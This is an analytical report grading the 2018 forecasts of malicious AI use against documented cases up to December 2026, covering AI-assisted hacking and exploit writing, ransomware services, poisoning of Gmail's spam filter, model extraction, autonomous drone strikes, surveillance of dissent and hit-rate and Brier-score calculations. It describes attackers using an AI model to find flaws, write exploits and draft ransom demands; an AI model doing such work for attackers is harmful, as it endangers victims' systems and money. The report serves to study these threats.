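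AI does not fully explain why defenders have less time to respond. Mandiant, now part of Google, put the average time from patch to exploitation at 63 days in 2018 and 2019 and at 5 days in 2023, so most of the fall happened before any documented use of AI to write exploits. Google Cloud's *Cloud Threat Horizons Report* attributes 2.9% of break-ins among its customers in the first half of 2025 to flaws in other companies' software, and 44.5% in the second half. Attackers mostly used flaws that were already public. These findings are consistent with faster, more automated attacks, but the data cover only some customers and don't show how many of the attackers used AI.

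Zero-days are flaws that attackers exploit before the software's maker knows of them. They are harder to defend against because no fix exists. Google counted an average of eight a month in 2025 and 11 a month earlier in 2026, then 22 in August 2026. In May 2026, Google reported the first zero-day exploit that it believed a hacker had developed with AI. According to Google's *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses*, the hacker planned to use it widely, and Google's discovery may have prevented that.

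The August figure could mean that AI is helping attackers find more flaws. It could also mean that investigators are catching more of these attacks, or that hackers are using flaws they had kept secret before defenders' AI finds them. One month of data is too little to choose between these explanations.

The 2018 report was more accurate about who would be protected. Brundage and colleagues expected governments and big companies to adopt AI defences first, leaving small businesses, poorer states and individuals exposed unless common products had protection built in. Project Glasswing followed that order, going first to selected organisations, many of them large technology companies. Those companies' repairs reach ordinary users through automatic updates, but a small firm that runs its own website has to notice and install them itself, and now has days at most to do so.

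No official body has measured how AI has changed the number of successful intrusions, so nobody can say whether attackers or defenders are ahead overall. AI can now find and repair flaws, as hoped, but it is much less clear that this has been enough to counter automated hacking.

### Stages for seven scenarios

The flaw-discovery scenario was already at stage 1 or higher in February 2023, because researchers had been using machine learning to look for flaws long before then. In the Chinese espionage campaign, Claude found weaknesses in the victims' systems and wrote exploits for them, which is enough for stage 2. The evidence is weaker if the flaw must be previously unknown, because Google only inferred AI's role in the zero-day exploit it reported in May 2026.

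Automated hacking reached stage 3 in November 2025. By then, Ukraine's government team and Anthropic had documented AI use by Russian military hackers, a criminal extortionist and a Chinese state-sponsored group, all within about four months. The scenario doesn't require full autonomy, since it allows AI to work alongside people. The first documented cases came nine years after DARPA's first contest, and routine use followed within months. The forecast about evading detection has the least support, because the tools in Google's November case were easy to detect.

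**Human-like denial of service.** In this scenario, a crowd of AI agents imitates human visitors and overwhelms a website. No case has turned up in English-language news or security reports at either date. Attackers already have cheap ways to flood a site, and Buchanan and colleagues doubted that machine learning would greatly increase the speed or scale of the hijacked networks attackers use. Programs that collect text to train AI have overloaded some websites, but the programs' owners weren't trying to take the sites down.

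**Criminal service tasks.** Brundage and colleagues gave payment processing and talking to ransomware victims as examples. Claude's work on the extortionist's ransom demands puts this forecast at stage 2. The closest match to the forecast's wording is an AI chatbot for negotiating with victims, which the ransomware group GLOBAL offered its partners, according to a July 2025 report by the security company EclecticIQ. AI may be common in this trade. *INC and The Gentlemen Ransomware Affiliates Expose 8,257 AI Messages* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that researchers found the messages on seven exposed servers linked to partners of those two groups.

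**Choice of targets.** This capability was already at stage 1 because ZeroFox's tweet-writing tool also chose its targets. The scenario describes software that estimates people's wealth and willingness to pay to decide whom to attack. The extortionist used Claude for a similar estimate, but only after breaking in. Underhill (2026) reports in *AI Cyberattacks* that attackers now use AI to identify high-value targets, which supports stage 2 on a lenient reading.

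**Attacks on AI used in applications.** Attackers were already doing this when the 2018 report came out. A Google researcher wrote that year that spammers had made at least four large attempts, starting in late November 2017, to corrupt Gmail's spam filter by reporting junk mail as legitimate. The scenario describes this kind of data poisoning, so it had reached stage 2 before the forecast was a year old. Attackers have since turned to the software around AI models. Digital Watch reports that they have compromised tools that connect companies' systems to AI models, and Cybersecurity Dive reports that they target companies' own AI models to steal credentials. These later attacks exploit weaknesses in ordinary software more than weaknesses in machine learning.

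**Model extraction** means copying an AI system by sending it many questions and studying the answers. Researchers had done this before 2018. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to train their own models on Claude's answers. The scenario describes copying a model's internal parameters, but training on answers copies its abilities instead, so the case counts only on a lenient reading. Anthropic also competes with the companies it accused.

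None of the seven has reached stage 4, because no official or scholarly source has counted the harm.

| Scenario | February 2023 | December 2026 | AI's contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flaw discovery | At least 1 | At least 2 | Cost-saving |
| Automated hacking | At least 1 | 3 | Cost-saving |
| Human-like denial of service | No case found | No case found | None known |
| Criminal service tasks | No case found | At least 2 | Cost-saving |
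| Choice of targets | At least 1 | At least 1 strict, at least 2 lenient | Cost-saving |
| Attacks on AI used in applications | At least 2 | At least 2 | AI was the target |
| Model extraction | At least 1 | At least 1 strict, at least 2 lenient | AI was the target |

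## Checking the forecasts of drone attacks

Five of the 19 scenarios in the 2018 report concern physical attacks, mostly with drones. Drones have since become one of the main weapons of war, and militants and drug cartels use them too. But human pilots flew nearly all the drones that caused harm, and nobody has yet documented an autonomous terrorist attack like those in the most frightening forecasts.

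### What forecasters expected

The 2015 open letter on the Future of Life Institute website defines autonomous weapons narrowly. Its example is an armed quadcopter (a small drone with four rotors) that searches for people who meet certain criteria and kills them. The definition excludes cruise missiles, and drones whose human pilots make all the targeting decisions.

Two years later Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, presented a short film called "Slaughterbots" at a United Nations meeting in Geneva (Cussins, 2017, *AI Researchers Create Video to Call for Autonomous Weapons Ban at UN*). In the film, a company boss shows off a tiny drone that recognises faces and kills with an explosive charge. Terrorists soon get such drones and commit mass killings.

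Every drone in the film was computer-generated, so it did not demonstrate a working weapon. Russell was more specific in an interview with Crowder (2017) for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. He thought his team could, within a few months, build a single quadcopter that finds a particular person inside a building and hands them a rose, and that a wartime crash programme could mass-produce an armed version in less than two years. He also said, as the film does not, that somebody with a few dozen drones may as well pilot them, because human pilots were still better, and that autonomy becomes necessary only for tens of thousands. If he was right, armies would want autonomous drones long before terrorists did.

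The film's best-known critic was Paul Scharre, who had led the Pentagon working group on autonomy in weapons and was a co-author of the 2018 report. In an article excerpted by CNAS (2017), his think tank, he called the film "very much science fiction". He accepted that the technology existed but, according to Mind Matters, disputed four assumptions: that governments would mass-produce tiny drones as weapons of mass destruction, that no defence would work, that governments could not keep military weapons from terrorists, and that terrorists could launch large coordinated attacks. He later said, in a comment carried by CNAS (2018), that such disagreements are as much about politics and institutions as about engineering.

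Brundage and colleagues predicted that autonomy would let one person do more damage by launching many drones at once. Attackers could also strike from farther away and set up attacks further in advance, even where no radio link works. Defences would lag because detecting and stopping drones is expensive. Airports and military bases could afford it, but crowded public places could not. Brundage and colleagues expected the gap between attack and defence to grow in the near term, and noted that drones were a threat even without AI.

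These warnings combine three predictions that can come true separately: people will use drones as weapons, AI on board will steer the drones or choose their targets, and the attackers will be terrorists or criminals rather than soldiers.

### Armed groups and their pilots

The Islamic State's drone attacks had settled the first and third questions before the 2018 report came out. In October 2016 a bomb hidden in one of its drones killed two Kurdish soldiers who were examining it. *The Islamic State and Drones* (Rassler, 2018) reports that by the spring of 2017 the group was carrying out 60 to more than 100 drone bombings a month in Iraq and Syria. The group mostly used modified shop-bought quadcopters, and bought drones and parts from at least 16 companies in at least seven countries. The campaign caused few deaths and shrank quickly, to seven reported sightings in September 2017, but an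 American general called the drones his most daunting problem of 2016.

Other groups soon tried to overwhelm defences with several drones at once. According to Russia, 13 home-made drones attacked two of its bases in Syria in January 2018, flying to preset coordinates from more than 50 kilometres away. Scharre (2018) wrote in *Debating Slaughterbots and the Future of Autonomous Weapons* that several non-state groups had launched attacks of this kind within a few weeks.

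That August, two or three drones exploded near a military parade in Caracas where President Nicolás Maduro was speaking. They injured up to nine people and killed nobody. The government called it an assassination attempt, though others have questioned that account. Nothing suggests that AI guided the drones.

Mexican cartels began dropping explosives from drones around 2020, and by August 2023 the army had counted 260 such incidents that year. The Houthis in Yemen, Hizballah and Iraqi militias were among the most frequent attackers in GTTAC's *Terrorist Use of Drones* (2024), an analysis of a database of terrorist incidents. Iran backs all three, so they are poor examples of drones spreading without a state's help.

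Better examples come from the Sahel, the dry belt south of the Sahara, and its neighbours. In late October 2025 an Islamic State affiliate used armed drones in four simultaneous attacks on Nigerian forces, according to *Drone Terror Rising* (Solano, 2026). In September 2026 an al-Qaeda affiliate began an ambush near Niono in Mali with drones and killed at least four Russians (Noude, 2026, *AES : comment les djihadistes ont appris à frapper avec des drones*). The same affiliate and a separatist group filmed drone strikes during a joint assault on Mali's army and its Russian allies.

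In one of those videos, a quadcopter "locks on" to a Russian military vehicle and dives, according to *African insurgents take war to the skies with off-the-shelf drones* (Corey-Boulet, Lewis and colleagues, 2026). The phrase could describe software tracking a target or a pilot steering accurately by hand, and a viewer can't tell which from a video. The video alone should not move any scenario up a stage.

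### The Kargu-2 in Libya

The most famous candidate for the first autonomous attack comes from Libya's civil war. In spring 2020, forces of the UN-recognised government, with Turkish help, drove back Khalifa Haftar's troops. The UN Panel of Experts on Libya (2021) wrote that armed drones or "lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2" had hunted down retreating troops and supply convoys. The Kargu-2 is a Turkish quadcopter that dives into its target and explodes. The panel said these weapons were programmed to attack without a data link to an operator.

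News organisations reported that robots might have killed people on their own for the first time. The panel's words support less than that:

- The word "or" leaves open which weapons hit which targets.
- A drone programmed to work without a link may still have had one when it attacked.
- The panel did not say for certain that such a weapon killed anyone, as the Lieber Institute's *The Kargu-2 Autonomous Attack Drone* (2021) points out.

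Readers have also misunderstood a phrase about "significant casualties". An article in The Verge, reprinted in Rešlová's teaching case *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, applies it to Haftar's retreating forces. In the panel's text, the phrase follows a mention of his anti-aircraft systems and seems to refer to those.

Experts quoted in the same article disagreed. Zachary Kallenborn, who studies drone warfare, thought the panel "heavily implies" that the drones used machine learning to find targets. Jack McDonald of King's College London replied that the Kargu-2 could work autonomously but nobody knew whether it had. *Libya's UAV Strike Should Galvanize Efforts to Do Something About Autonomous Weapons*, an article from UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, describes the drones as "probably not quite killer robots" because people had still programmed the mission.

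A Turkish official, İsmail Demir, insisted that a person always gives the final order (TurDef's *Demir Denies UN Report*), and the manufacturer denied that the drone could strike autonomously (Shephard Media's *Turkish drone maker denies autonomous strike capability*). Both had an interest in denying autonomous attacks. The manufacturer had also advertised machine learning that could respond to vehicles and people, which doesn't fit well with its denial.

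Kallenborn noted that a Kargu-2 attacking autonomously looks exactly like one with a pilot, so better witnesses might not have helped. The case is therefore stage 1 or 2, and disputed. The score also depends on what counts as autonomous. Since the 1980s Israel has made the Harpy, a drone that can circle for hours and dives onto any enemy radar it detects. If the Harpy counts, the letter's signatories were predicting something that already existed.

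### Ukraine

Both sides in Ukraine use drones on a scale that no forecaster described. In early 2025 a senior Ukrainian member of parliament estimated that drones caused about 70% of casualties. UN human rights monitors counted 395 civilians killed and 2,635 injured by short-range drones between February 2022 and April 2025.

Pilots usually steer these drones by watching live video. Jamming often cuts the radio link in the last few hundred metres, so engineers added software, called terminal guidance, that keeps the drone on a target after the pilot has chosen it. This makes the drone more accurate, but a person still chooses the target, so it doesn't meet the open letter's definition.

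Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that such software raises the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20% to 70–80%. She also reported that Ukraine bought nearly 2 million drones in 2024, about 10,000 of them AI-enhanced. At those rates, out of every 1,000 drones, the five with AI guidance would score about four hits and the other 995 about 150. AI-guided drones would therefore account for roughly 2 to 3% of the hits, and some of those would have happened without AI. This estimate ignores drones bought by volunteers, and the share has probably grown since, but it would have to grow many times over before AI accounted for most of the casualties.

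Operation Spiderweb, Ukraine's attack on Russian air bases on 1 June 2025, was the kind of surprise attack that forecasters feared. Ukrainian agents hid 117 drones in lorries, had them driven close to the bases, and launched them by remote control. Ukraine said it had hit 41 aircraft, while American officials estimated about 20. President Zelenskyy said each drone had its own pilot, and Ukraine's security service said software could take over if a drone lost its signal. AI was therefore a backup. The operation needed more than a hundred pilots and over a year of planning, so it was far from a case of one person launching many drones.

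The attack also contradicts part of the forecast about defence. Brundage and colleagues expected guarded military sites to be the best protected, but the drones hit bases that held some of Russia's most valuable bombers.

The clearest case of a weapon choosing its own target came a year later. On 6 July 2026 a Russian drone attacked a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia and killed three people sheltering nearby. Ukrainian investigators found no antenna in the wreckage, only a small Nvidia computer of a kind sold to hobbyists, according to *The AI drone that killed on its own* (Staples, 2026), which draws on reporting in The New York Times. The software was trained to recognise propane tanks, but the drone missed them and hit a wall.

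Ukraine is a party to the war, so its investigators have a stake in the findings, but the missing antenna is a kind of physical evidence that was never available from Libya. How much AI added is less clear. An ordinary autopilot could have flown to the station's coordinates, so the software was needed only to improve the aim at the end, and it failed to do so.

Armies have also begun to use groups of drones that coordinate with one another. Israel reportedly used such a swarm to find targets in Gaza in May 2021. In September 2025 The Wall Street Journal reported that Ukrainian units had used swarm software more than 100 times, usually with about three drones, and that the software cut the crew for such a mission from nine people to three. This fits the forecast that autonomy would let fewer people do more damage, though the Ukrainian swarms were far smaller than the thousands of drones in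 "Slaughterbots".

| Case | Did AI steer the drone or choose its target? | Was the attacker a terrorist or criminal group? |
|---|---|---|
| Islamic State, 2016–17 | No | Yes |
| Caracas, 2018 | No evidence | Disputed |
| Kargu-2 in Libya, 2020 | Disputed | No, government forces |
| Mexican cartels, since about 2020 | No evidence | Yes |
| Operation Spiderweb, 2025 | Only as a backup | No, a state |
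| Insurgents in Mali, 2026 | No evidence | Yes |
| Zaporizhzhia, 2026 | Yes | No, an army |

No row has a "yes" in both columns.

The 2015 letter's engineering forecast was fairly accurate. Its signatories expected autonomous weapons to be feasible "within years, not decades", and the strike in Zaporizhzhia came eleven years later. They also predicted that these weapons would become as cheap and common as Kalashnikovs. That came true of small drones with human pilots, which the letter explicitly excluded from its definition of autonomous weapons. Their forecast that terrorists would get autonomous weapons has not yet come true.

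### Does war count as misuse?

Brundage and colleagues defined malicious use loosely, as any practice intended to compromise the security of individuals, groups or a society. That would cover almost every act of war. But their physical scenarios are about terrorists, unskilled individuals and small groups, and they excluded conflicts that escalate because autonomous weapons act too fast. There are three reasonable ways to draw the line, and each leads to a different verdict:

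- **Only groups and individuals count.** The forecast of drone attacks came true, but no attack in which AI chose or tracked the target is on record.
- **States count when they attack unlawfully**, for example by targeting civilians. In May 2025 a UN commission concluded that Russian drone attacks on civilians in the Kherson region were crimes against humanity, but pilots flew those drones and could see their victims. Vandermeersch (2026), in *A Recurring Pattern*, describes strikes by Mali's own army that reportedly killed civilians, and again there is no sign that AI mattered. One killing fits better. In November 2020 Israeli agents reportedly shot the Iranian nuclear scientist Mohsen Fakhrizadeh with a machine gun that they fired by satellite from more than 1,000 miles away. Software corrected the aim for the delay in the signal. The Zaporizhzhia strike belongs here too if the petrol station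 was not a lawful target.
- **All warfare counts.** Then Ukraine supplies first cases for most of the scenarios, and AI-guided attacks are probably common.

Judging attacks by whether they broke the law comes closest to what people ordinarily mean by misuse. Under this standard, an army that hunts civilians with AI-guided drones is misusing AI, but a soldier who uses one to stop an invading tank is not. However, someone has to make a legal judgement about each attack, and courts have ruled on very few.

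### Why terrorists have not used autonomous drones

The best-supported explanation is that piloted drones were good enough. The Islamic State carried out dozens of bombings a month with them at its peak, and insurgents in Mali have used them against Russian forces. It also fits Russell's point that autonomy is worth the trouble only in very large attacks.

Jamming supports the same explanation. In Ukraine, jamming, which forecasters usually treat as a defence, pushed engineers towards AI, because a drone that steers itself doesn't need a signal from its pilot. Groups that face less jamming have less reason to use AI. Both armies also avoid jamming without AI, by flying drones controlled through a long fibre-optic cable.

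There is good evidence that police have stopped attacks, although the plots they stopped involved ordinary drones. *Persistent Threat of Drone-Enabled Lone Actor Terrorism* (Dass, 2026) found that most drone plots by lone attackers never led to an attack. In October 2025, Belgian police uncovered a drone plot against the prime minister, Bart De Wever. In the United States, Skylar Philippi pleaded guilty to planning to fly an explosive drone into a power station in Tennessee. Prosecutors said he had tried to buy the explosives from undercover FBI staff.

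Philippi's case is also evidence that explosives are hard to get, a difficulty that Brundage and colleagues had named as a safeguard. Small commercial drones carry only about 2 to 5 kilograms, according to Dass, so even a successful attack would probably kill few people, though it might cause panic. Autonomy doesn't make explosives easier to get or increase the weight a drone can carry.

Lack of skill is a weaker explanation than it used to be. In 2017 Russell thought the job would take a good team of PhD students and postdocs. In 2024 Luis Wenus, an entrepreneur, said he had made a small drone chase people in a few hours, as a warning of what terrorists could do. *On the Horizon*, a 2025 article from the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, argues that innovations from Ukraine are lowering the barriers further. If lack of skill had been the main obstacle, autonomous attacks should have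 started to appear by now.

The attackers' aims matter too, and few forecasters discussed them. An article in the online magazine War on the Rocks argues that militant groups seldom use drones against civilians because sustained bombing is hard to organise and terrorist attacks can damage the groups politically. This helps explain why the gap in defences has done less harm than Brundage and colleagues feared. The gap is real. Allen (2026) concludes in *Lessons from Africa’s Drone Wars* that easier access to drones has given armed groups in Africa an advantage, and that governments need several layers of defence. But these groups have mostly used drones against soldiers, and crowds in Western cities, which are just as exposed, have so far seen no deadly drone attack.

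Scharre's forecasts were therefore more accurate than the film-makers', though not on every point. Governments did not make tiny drones into weapons of mass destruction, and defences often work. His doubt that terrorists could launch large coordinated attacks looks weaker after the events in Nigeria and Mali. Whether governments could keep military weapons away from terrorists mattered less than either side thought, because the terrorists bought their drones in shops.

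### Stages for five scenarios

The grades below treat a technique that only researchers or armies have shown as stage 1 when only groups and individuals count.

**Repurposed commercial systems.** On a lenient reading, an attack with any commercial drone counts, because software keeps the drone stable in the air. Rival Mexican cartels and rebels in Myanmar were routinely carrying out such attacks by February 2023. On a strict reading, AI has to help carry out the attack itself, and no terrorist is known to have used it that way. The scenario also covers driverless vehicles used as weapons. It is limited to terrorists, so attacks by armies don't affect the result.

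**High-skill attacks by low-skill people.** The 2018 report's example is a self-aiming sniper rifle. An American company had sold a similar rifle since about 2013, but no known attacker has used one. In war, the closest match to the forecast is terminal guidance, which does the hardest part of a drone pilot's job. On a lenient reading, advice from a chatbot also counts. American investigators said that the man who bombed a fertility clinic in Palm Springs in May 2025 had asked a chatbot about explosives, though he may have been able to find the same information with a search engine. Subrahmanian (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, expects AI to affect terrorism in similarly subtle ways, through planning, propaganda and recruitment.

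**Larger attacks by few people, and swarms.** The American military had flown a swarm of 103 small drones in a 2016 test, so both scenarios began at stage 1, and only armies have taken them further.

**Attacks removed in time and space.** The drones that flew to preset coordinates in Syria in January 2018 count on a lenient reading, but they needed only an autopilot. A strict reading requires software that finds the target without a link to a person. The first such attack may have happened in Libya, and one did happen in Zaporizhzhia. If attacks by states count only when they are unlawful, Fakhrizadeh's killing puts this scenario at stage 2 by February 2023, but only on a lenient reading, because a person still fired the gun.

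| Scenario | Groups and individuals only, February 2023 | Groups and individuals only, December 2026 | Armies included, February 2023 | Armies included, December 2026 | AI's contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repurposed commercial systems | 1 strict, 3 lenient | 1 strict, 3 lenient | No change | No change | Incidental |
| High-skill attacks by low-skill people | 1 | 1 strict, 2 lenient | At least 1 | At least 2 | Cost-saving; incidental for chatbots |
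| Larger attacks by few people | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | Cost-saving |
| Swarms | 1 | 1 | 2, on press reports | 2 | Cost-saving |
| Attacks removed in time and space | 1 strict, at least 2 lenient | 1 strict, at least 2 lenient | 1 or 2 strict, disputed | 2 strict | Incidental for autopilots, otherwise cost-saving |

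## Computing a hit rate for the 2018 report

A hit rate is the share of forecasts that reached a given stage by a given date. Two of the 19 scenarios still need a grade before anyone can compute the hit rate. One is about governments that use AI to watch their critics, and the other is about online platforms whose ranking software steers what people see and do.

### Automated surveillance of dissent

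Brundage and colleagues described states extending their powers by using software to process images and sound on a massive scale, partly to suppress debate. They reasoned that many authoritarian governments could already collect data on most citizens but could not afford to make much use of it. AI would lower the cost, for instance by analysing social networks to identify likely leaders, or by choosing which video clips an officer should watch.

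Police in China's western region of Xinjiang were already doing something similar. They used a data system that combined information from checkpoints, cameras and phones to produce lists of suspects. According to a leaked official bulletin that journalists published in 2019, the system flagged 24,412 people in one week of June 2017, and officials sent 15,683 of them to "education and training". AI may have contributed little to those lists. When Human Rights Watch reverse-engineered the police app connected to the system, it found simple rules, such as flagging someone who drives a car registered to another person. But Xinjiang's police also used face-recognition cameras, which fit the scenario better.

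Other governments used face recognition against protesters. In August 2019 Nikolay Glukhin rode the Moscow metro with a life-size cardboard figure of a jailed activist, and police arrested him a few days later. The European Court of Human Rights concluded in 2023 that the police had used face recognition to find him and had violated his rights. Ugandan police acknowledged using face recognition cameras to find people after protests in November 2020, and Russian police used them again after rallies for the opposition leader Alexei Navalny in early 2021.

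With Xinjiang, that makes three unrelated governments within a year, so the scenario had reached stage 3 by early 2021. On a lenient reading it had reached stage 4, because the leaked bulletin is an official count of people detained. AI mostly saved labour; the Moscow police, for example, had Glukhin's picture and could have searched for him by hand.

### Steering what people see

In the other scenario, somebody uses a platform's ranking software to manipulate users by driving them towards or away from certain content. Brundage and colleagues gave two examples. Facebook had altered the news feeds of more than half a million users to see whether this changed the mood of their own posts, which it did slightly. Google's parent company had said it would rank the Russian state outlets Russia Today and Sputnik lower in its results. A scorer could call Google's decision manipulation or a defence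 against it, and Brundage and colleagues acknowledged that the same tools serve both purposes.

Facebook's experiment belongs at stage 1 because researchers ran it as a study. In March 2022 China began requiring companies with recommendation algorithms to spread "positive energy", a Communist Party term for uplifting content that fits the official line. On a lenient reading, the rule reaches stage 2, although outsiders can't see how much it changed people's feeds.

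The best evidence for a strict reading comes from Romania. In December 2024 its Constitutional Court annulled the first round of the presidential election, won by Călin Georgescu, a little-known nationalist with a large TikTok following. The court found that his promotion had abusively exploited social media algorithms. It relied on declassified intelligence documents rather than evidence tested at a trial, so the finding supports stage 2, but not very firmly.

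### All 19 scenarios

A plus sign in the table means "at least". For the five physical scenarios, the table counts only attacks by groups and individuals, not armies.

| Scenario | Feb 2023, strict | Feb 2023, lenient | Dec 2026, strict | Dec 2026, lenient | AI's contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Digital** | | | | | |
| Automated social engineering | 1+ | 1+ | 2+ | 3 | Cost-saving; probably decisive at Arup |
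| Flaw discovery | 1+ | 1+ | 2+ | 2+ | Cost-saving |
| Automated hacking | 1+ | 1+ | 3 | 3 | Cost-saving |
| Human-like denial of service | No case | No case | No case | No case | None known |
| Criminal service tasks | No case | No case | 2+ | 2+ | Cost-saving |
| Choice of targets | 1+ | 1+ | 1+ | 2+ | Cost-saving |
| Attacks on AI used in applications | 2+ | 2+ | 2+ | 2+ | AI was the target |
| Model extraction | 1+ | 1+ | 1+ | 2+ | AI was the target |
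| **Physical** | | | | | |
| Repurposed commercial systems | 1 | 3 | 1 | 3 | Incidental |
| High-skill attacks by low-skill people | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | Incidental for chatbots |
| Larger attacks by few people | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | None known |
| Swarms | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | None known |
| Attacks removed in time and space | 1 | 2+ | 1 | 2+ | Incidental for autopilots |
| **Political** | | | | | |
| State surveillance of dissent | 3 | 4 | 3 | 4 | Cost-saving |
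| Fabricated video and audio | 1 | 2 | 1 | 3 | Cost-saving |
| Personalised disinformation | 0 | 1 | 1+ | 2+ | Cost-saving |
| Automated influence campaigns | 1+ | 2 | 1+ | 3 | Cost-saving, sometimes incidental |
| Flooding of information channels | 1 | 1 | 1+ | 2+ | Cost-saving |
| Manipulation of what platforms show | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2+ | Cost-saving |

Counting the scenarios that reached each stage gives these hit rates:

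| Threshold | Feb 2023, strict | Feb 2023, lenient | Dec 2026, strict | Dec 2026, lenient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stage 2 or higher | 2 of 19 (11%) | 7 of 19 (37%) | 7 of 19 (37%) | 16 of 19 (84%) |
| Stage 3 or higher | 1 of 19 (5%) | 2 of 19 (11%) | 2 of 19 (11%) | 6 of 19 (32%) |
| Stage 4 | 0 of 19 | 1 of 19 (5%) | 0 of 19 | 1 of 19 (5%) |

The hit rate for the same 19 scenarios ranges from 0% to 84%. Including attacks by armies raises the two stage 2 figures for December 2026 to 11 of 19 (58%) on a strict reading and 18 of 19 (95%) on a lenient one. The only scenario still without a case is the one in which a crowd of human-like bots overwhelms a website.

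On a strict reading, none of the five physical scenarios has reached stage 2, compared with five of the eight digital scenarios and two of the six political ones.

Stage 3 is probably the most useful threshold for someone deciding in 2018 where to spend money, because a single case rarely justifies a programme. By that threshold, between two and six of the 19 scenarios had come true by December 2026.

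### What was already true in 2018

On a lenient reading, four scenarios had already reached stage 2 when the report came out: surveillance in Xinjiang, spammers' attacks on Gmail's filter, the Islamic State's off-the-shelf drones, and the drones that flew to preset coordinates in Syria. Excluding these four, the lenient hit rate at stage 2 is 3 of 15 (20%) for February 2023 and 12 of 15 (80%) for December 2026.

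The strict figures change more. Only surveillance and attacks on AI systems had reached stage 2 by February 2023, and both had done so before the report came out, so on a strict reading no scenario is known to have gone from unused to used during the five years the report covered. Some criminals had probably begun writing phishing emails with ChatGPT by then, so the true number may be above zero. Without surveillance and attacks on AI systems, the strict figure by December 2026 is 5 of 17 (29%).

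### Counting only cases where AI mattered

Three of the 16 lenient hits in December 2026 depend on cases where AI was incidental: the armed commercial drones, the drones on autopilot, and the bomber who asked a chatbot about explosives. Dropping these hits leaves 13 of 19 (68%).

If AI has to be decisive, the rate falls to 1 of 19 (5%). The only scenario where AI was probably decisive is the Arup fraud, in which an employee trusted the faked colleagues on a video call. In February 2023 the rate was zero. A scorer could add the attacks on AI systems and the copying of models, since neither can happen without an AI system to attack, and reach 3 of 19 (16%). A scorer who thinks no police force could scan a whole city's faces by hand could also add surveillance and reach 4 of 19 (21%).

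That figure is low partly because the report's list of 19 misuses leaves out sexual deepfakes, where AI was most clearly decisive. It is also low because criminals mostly used AI to do familiar things for less money. The report predicted this for existing threats, so the low figure doesn't count against that prediction.

### Why a high rate proves little

The 84% hit rate is unimpressive because a naive rule that takes no expertise, such as "every attack that researchers have demonstrated will eventually be used once", would score nearly the same. Nearly all of the 19 scenarios relied on technology that researchers had at least begun to demonstrate, so under this rule almost all of them should happen. The list implies much the same if it is read as a forecast.

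Both also improve with time, because the list gives no dates. Suppose each demonstrated attack has a 20% chance per year (an invented figure) of a first documented case. After five years, 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%, of the attacks would have had one, and after almost nine years about 86% would.

The list could beat the rule only by leaving out demonstrated attacks that nobody went on to use. For example, researchers had shown by 2018 that a few changes to a stop sign could fool the software in a self-driving car, but no criminal is known to have caused a crash that way. Brundage and colleagues mentioned the stop sign in their general discussion but rightly did not make it a scenario. Nobody has tested whether they chose well overall by listing every attack that researchers had demonstrated by early 2018 and comparing the hit rate of the ones they picked with that of the rest.

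### The Brier score

Forecasts with probabilities allow a better test. The Brier score, named after the meteorologist Glenn Brier, is

(probability − outcome)²

where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A perfect forecast scores 0 and a confident wrong one scores 1. Somebody who always says 50% scores 0.25. A forecaster's overall score is the average over many questions.

Because the score squares the difference, forecasters do best by stating the probability they really believe. If an event has a true chance *q* and a forecaster states *p*, the expected score is *q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*², which simplifies to (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*). The forecaster can't change the second term, and the first is zero only when *p* equals *q*.

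In a 2017 poll at the Black Hat security conference, 62% of respondents expected hackers to use AI in attacks within 12 months. Treating that share as a probability gives a score of (0.62 − 0)² = 0.38 if no such attack occurred, which is worse than the 0.25 a 50% forecast would get. If at least one occurred, the score is (0.62 − 1)² = 0.14.

Nobody documented one in that period, so 0.38 is the better supported answer, though it isn't certain. eWeek quoted a McAfee vice president at Black Hat who said the security company was "now seeing systematic attacks against industry sectors" that used AI methods. McAfee was promoting a machine-learning product at the same conference.

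A larger problem is that 62% is a share of people, not a probability. Cylance's *Black Hat Attendees See AI as Double-Edged Sword* (2017) reports that the company, which sold AI-based security tools, asked 100 attendees, and 62 saw a "high possibility" that hackers could use AI for attacks. TelecomTV's *"Weaponised AI" will be used to carry out cyber attacks* adds that about 32% disagreed. The poll measured how many people leaned each way, but not how strongly, so it is consistent with very different average beliefs. If the 62 believers each meant a 70% chance and the other 38 meant 10%, the average belief was 47%, and the score is 0.22. If they meant 95% and 40%, the average was 74%, and the score is 0.55.

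The sample was also small and unusual. In a separate survey of 580 security professionals (Black Hat, 2017), most expected hackers to breach their own company within 12 months. Security professionals probably overestimate new attacks because their job is to worry about them.

The poll's score can be compared with those from the Good Judgment Project, which recruited thousands of volunteers for a forecasting tournament funded by US intelligence. AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* gives 0.32 as a middling score there and 0.132 as close to the best forecasters' scores. Those figures add the errors for "yes" and "no" together, so the equivalents under the formula above are half as large, 0.16 and 0.066. The poll's 0.38 looks poor next to them, but one question is little evidence of a forecaster's skill. Someone who is 80% sure of every answer and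 right 80% of the time scores 0.64 on the one question in five they get wrong.

The US intelligence agencies forecast that adversaries would "probably" try to use deepfakes against the United States or its allies. This forecast can also be scored, because the agencies' own standard defines "probably" as 55 to 80%. It had come true by mid-2024, which gives a score between 0.04 and 0.20. If the deadline had been February 2023, when the forecast was still unproven, the score would be between 0.30 and 0.64.

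The 19 scenarios have no probabilities, so they have no Brier score. If a reader in 2018 had given each of them a 70% chance of reaching stage 2, that reader's average score would have been 0.45 on the strict results for February 2023, which is much worse than guessing, and a respectable 0.15 on the lenient results for December 2026.

### The general claims

Brundage and colleagues also made broader predictions, which a table of scenarios doesn't capture. They expected AI to expand existing threats by letting more people attack, more often, and against more targets. Cases such as the lone hacker who reportedly broke into company websites for about 50 cents each support the prediction that more people would attack. There is less support for more frequent attacks, since phishing complaints fell as AI-written spam spread, or for more targets, since nobody has measured whether criminals now pursue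 victims they used to ignore.

The prediction of new kinds of attack came true quickly for imitated voices, with the first reported fraud in 2019. It has not come true for drone swarms too large for human pilots to control, as armies have used only small swarms.

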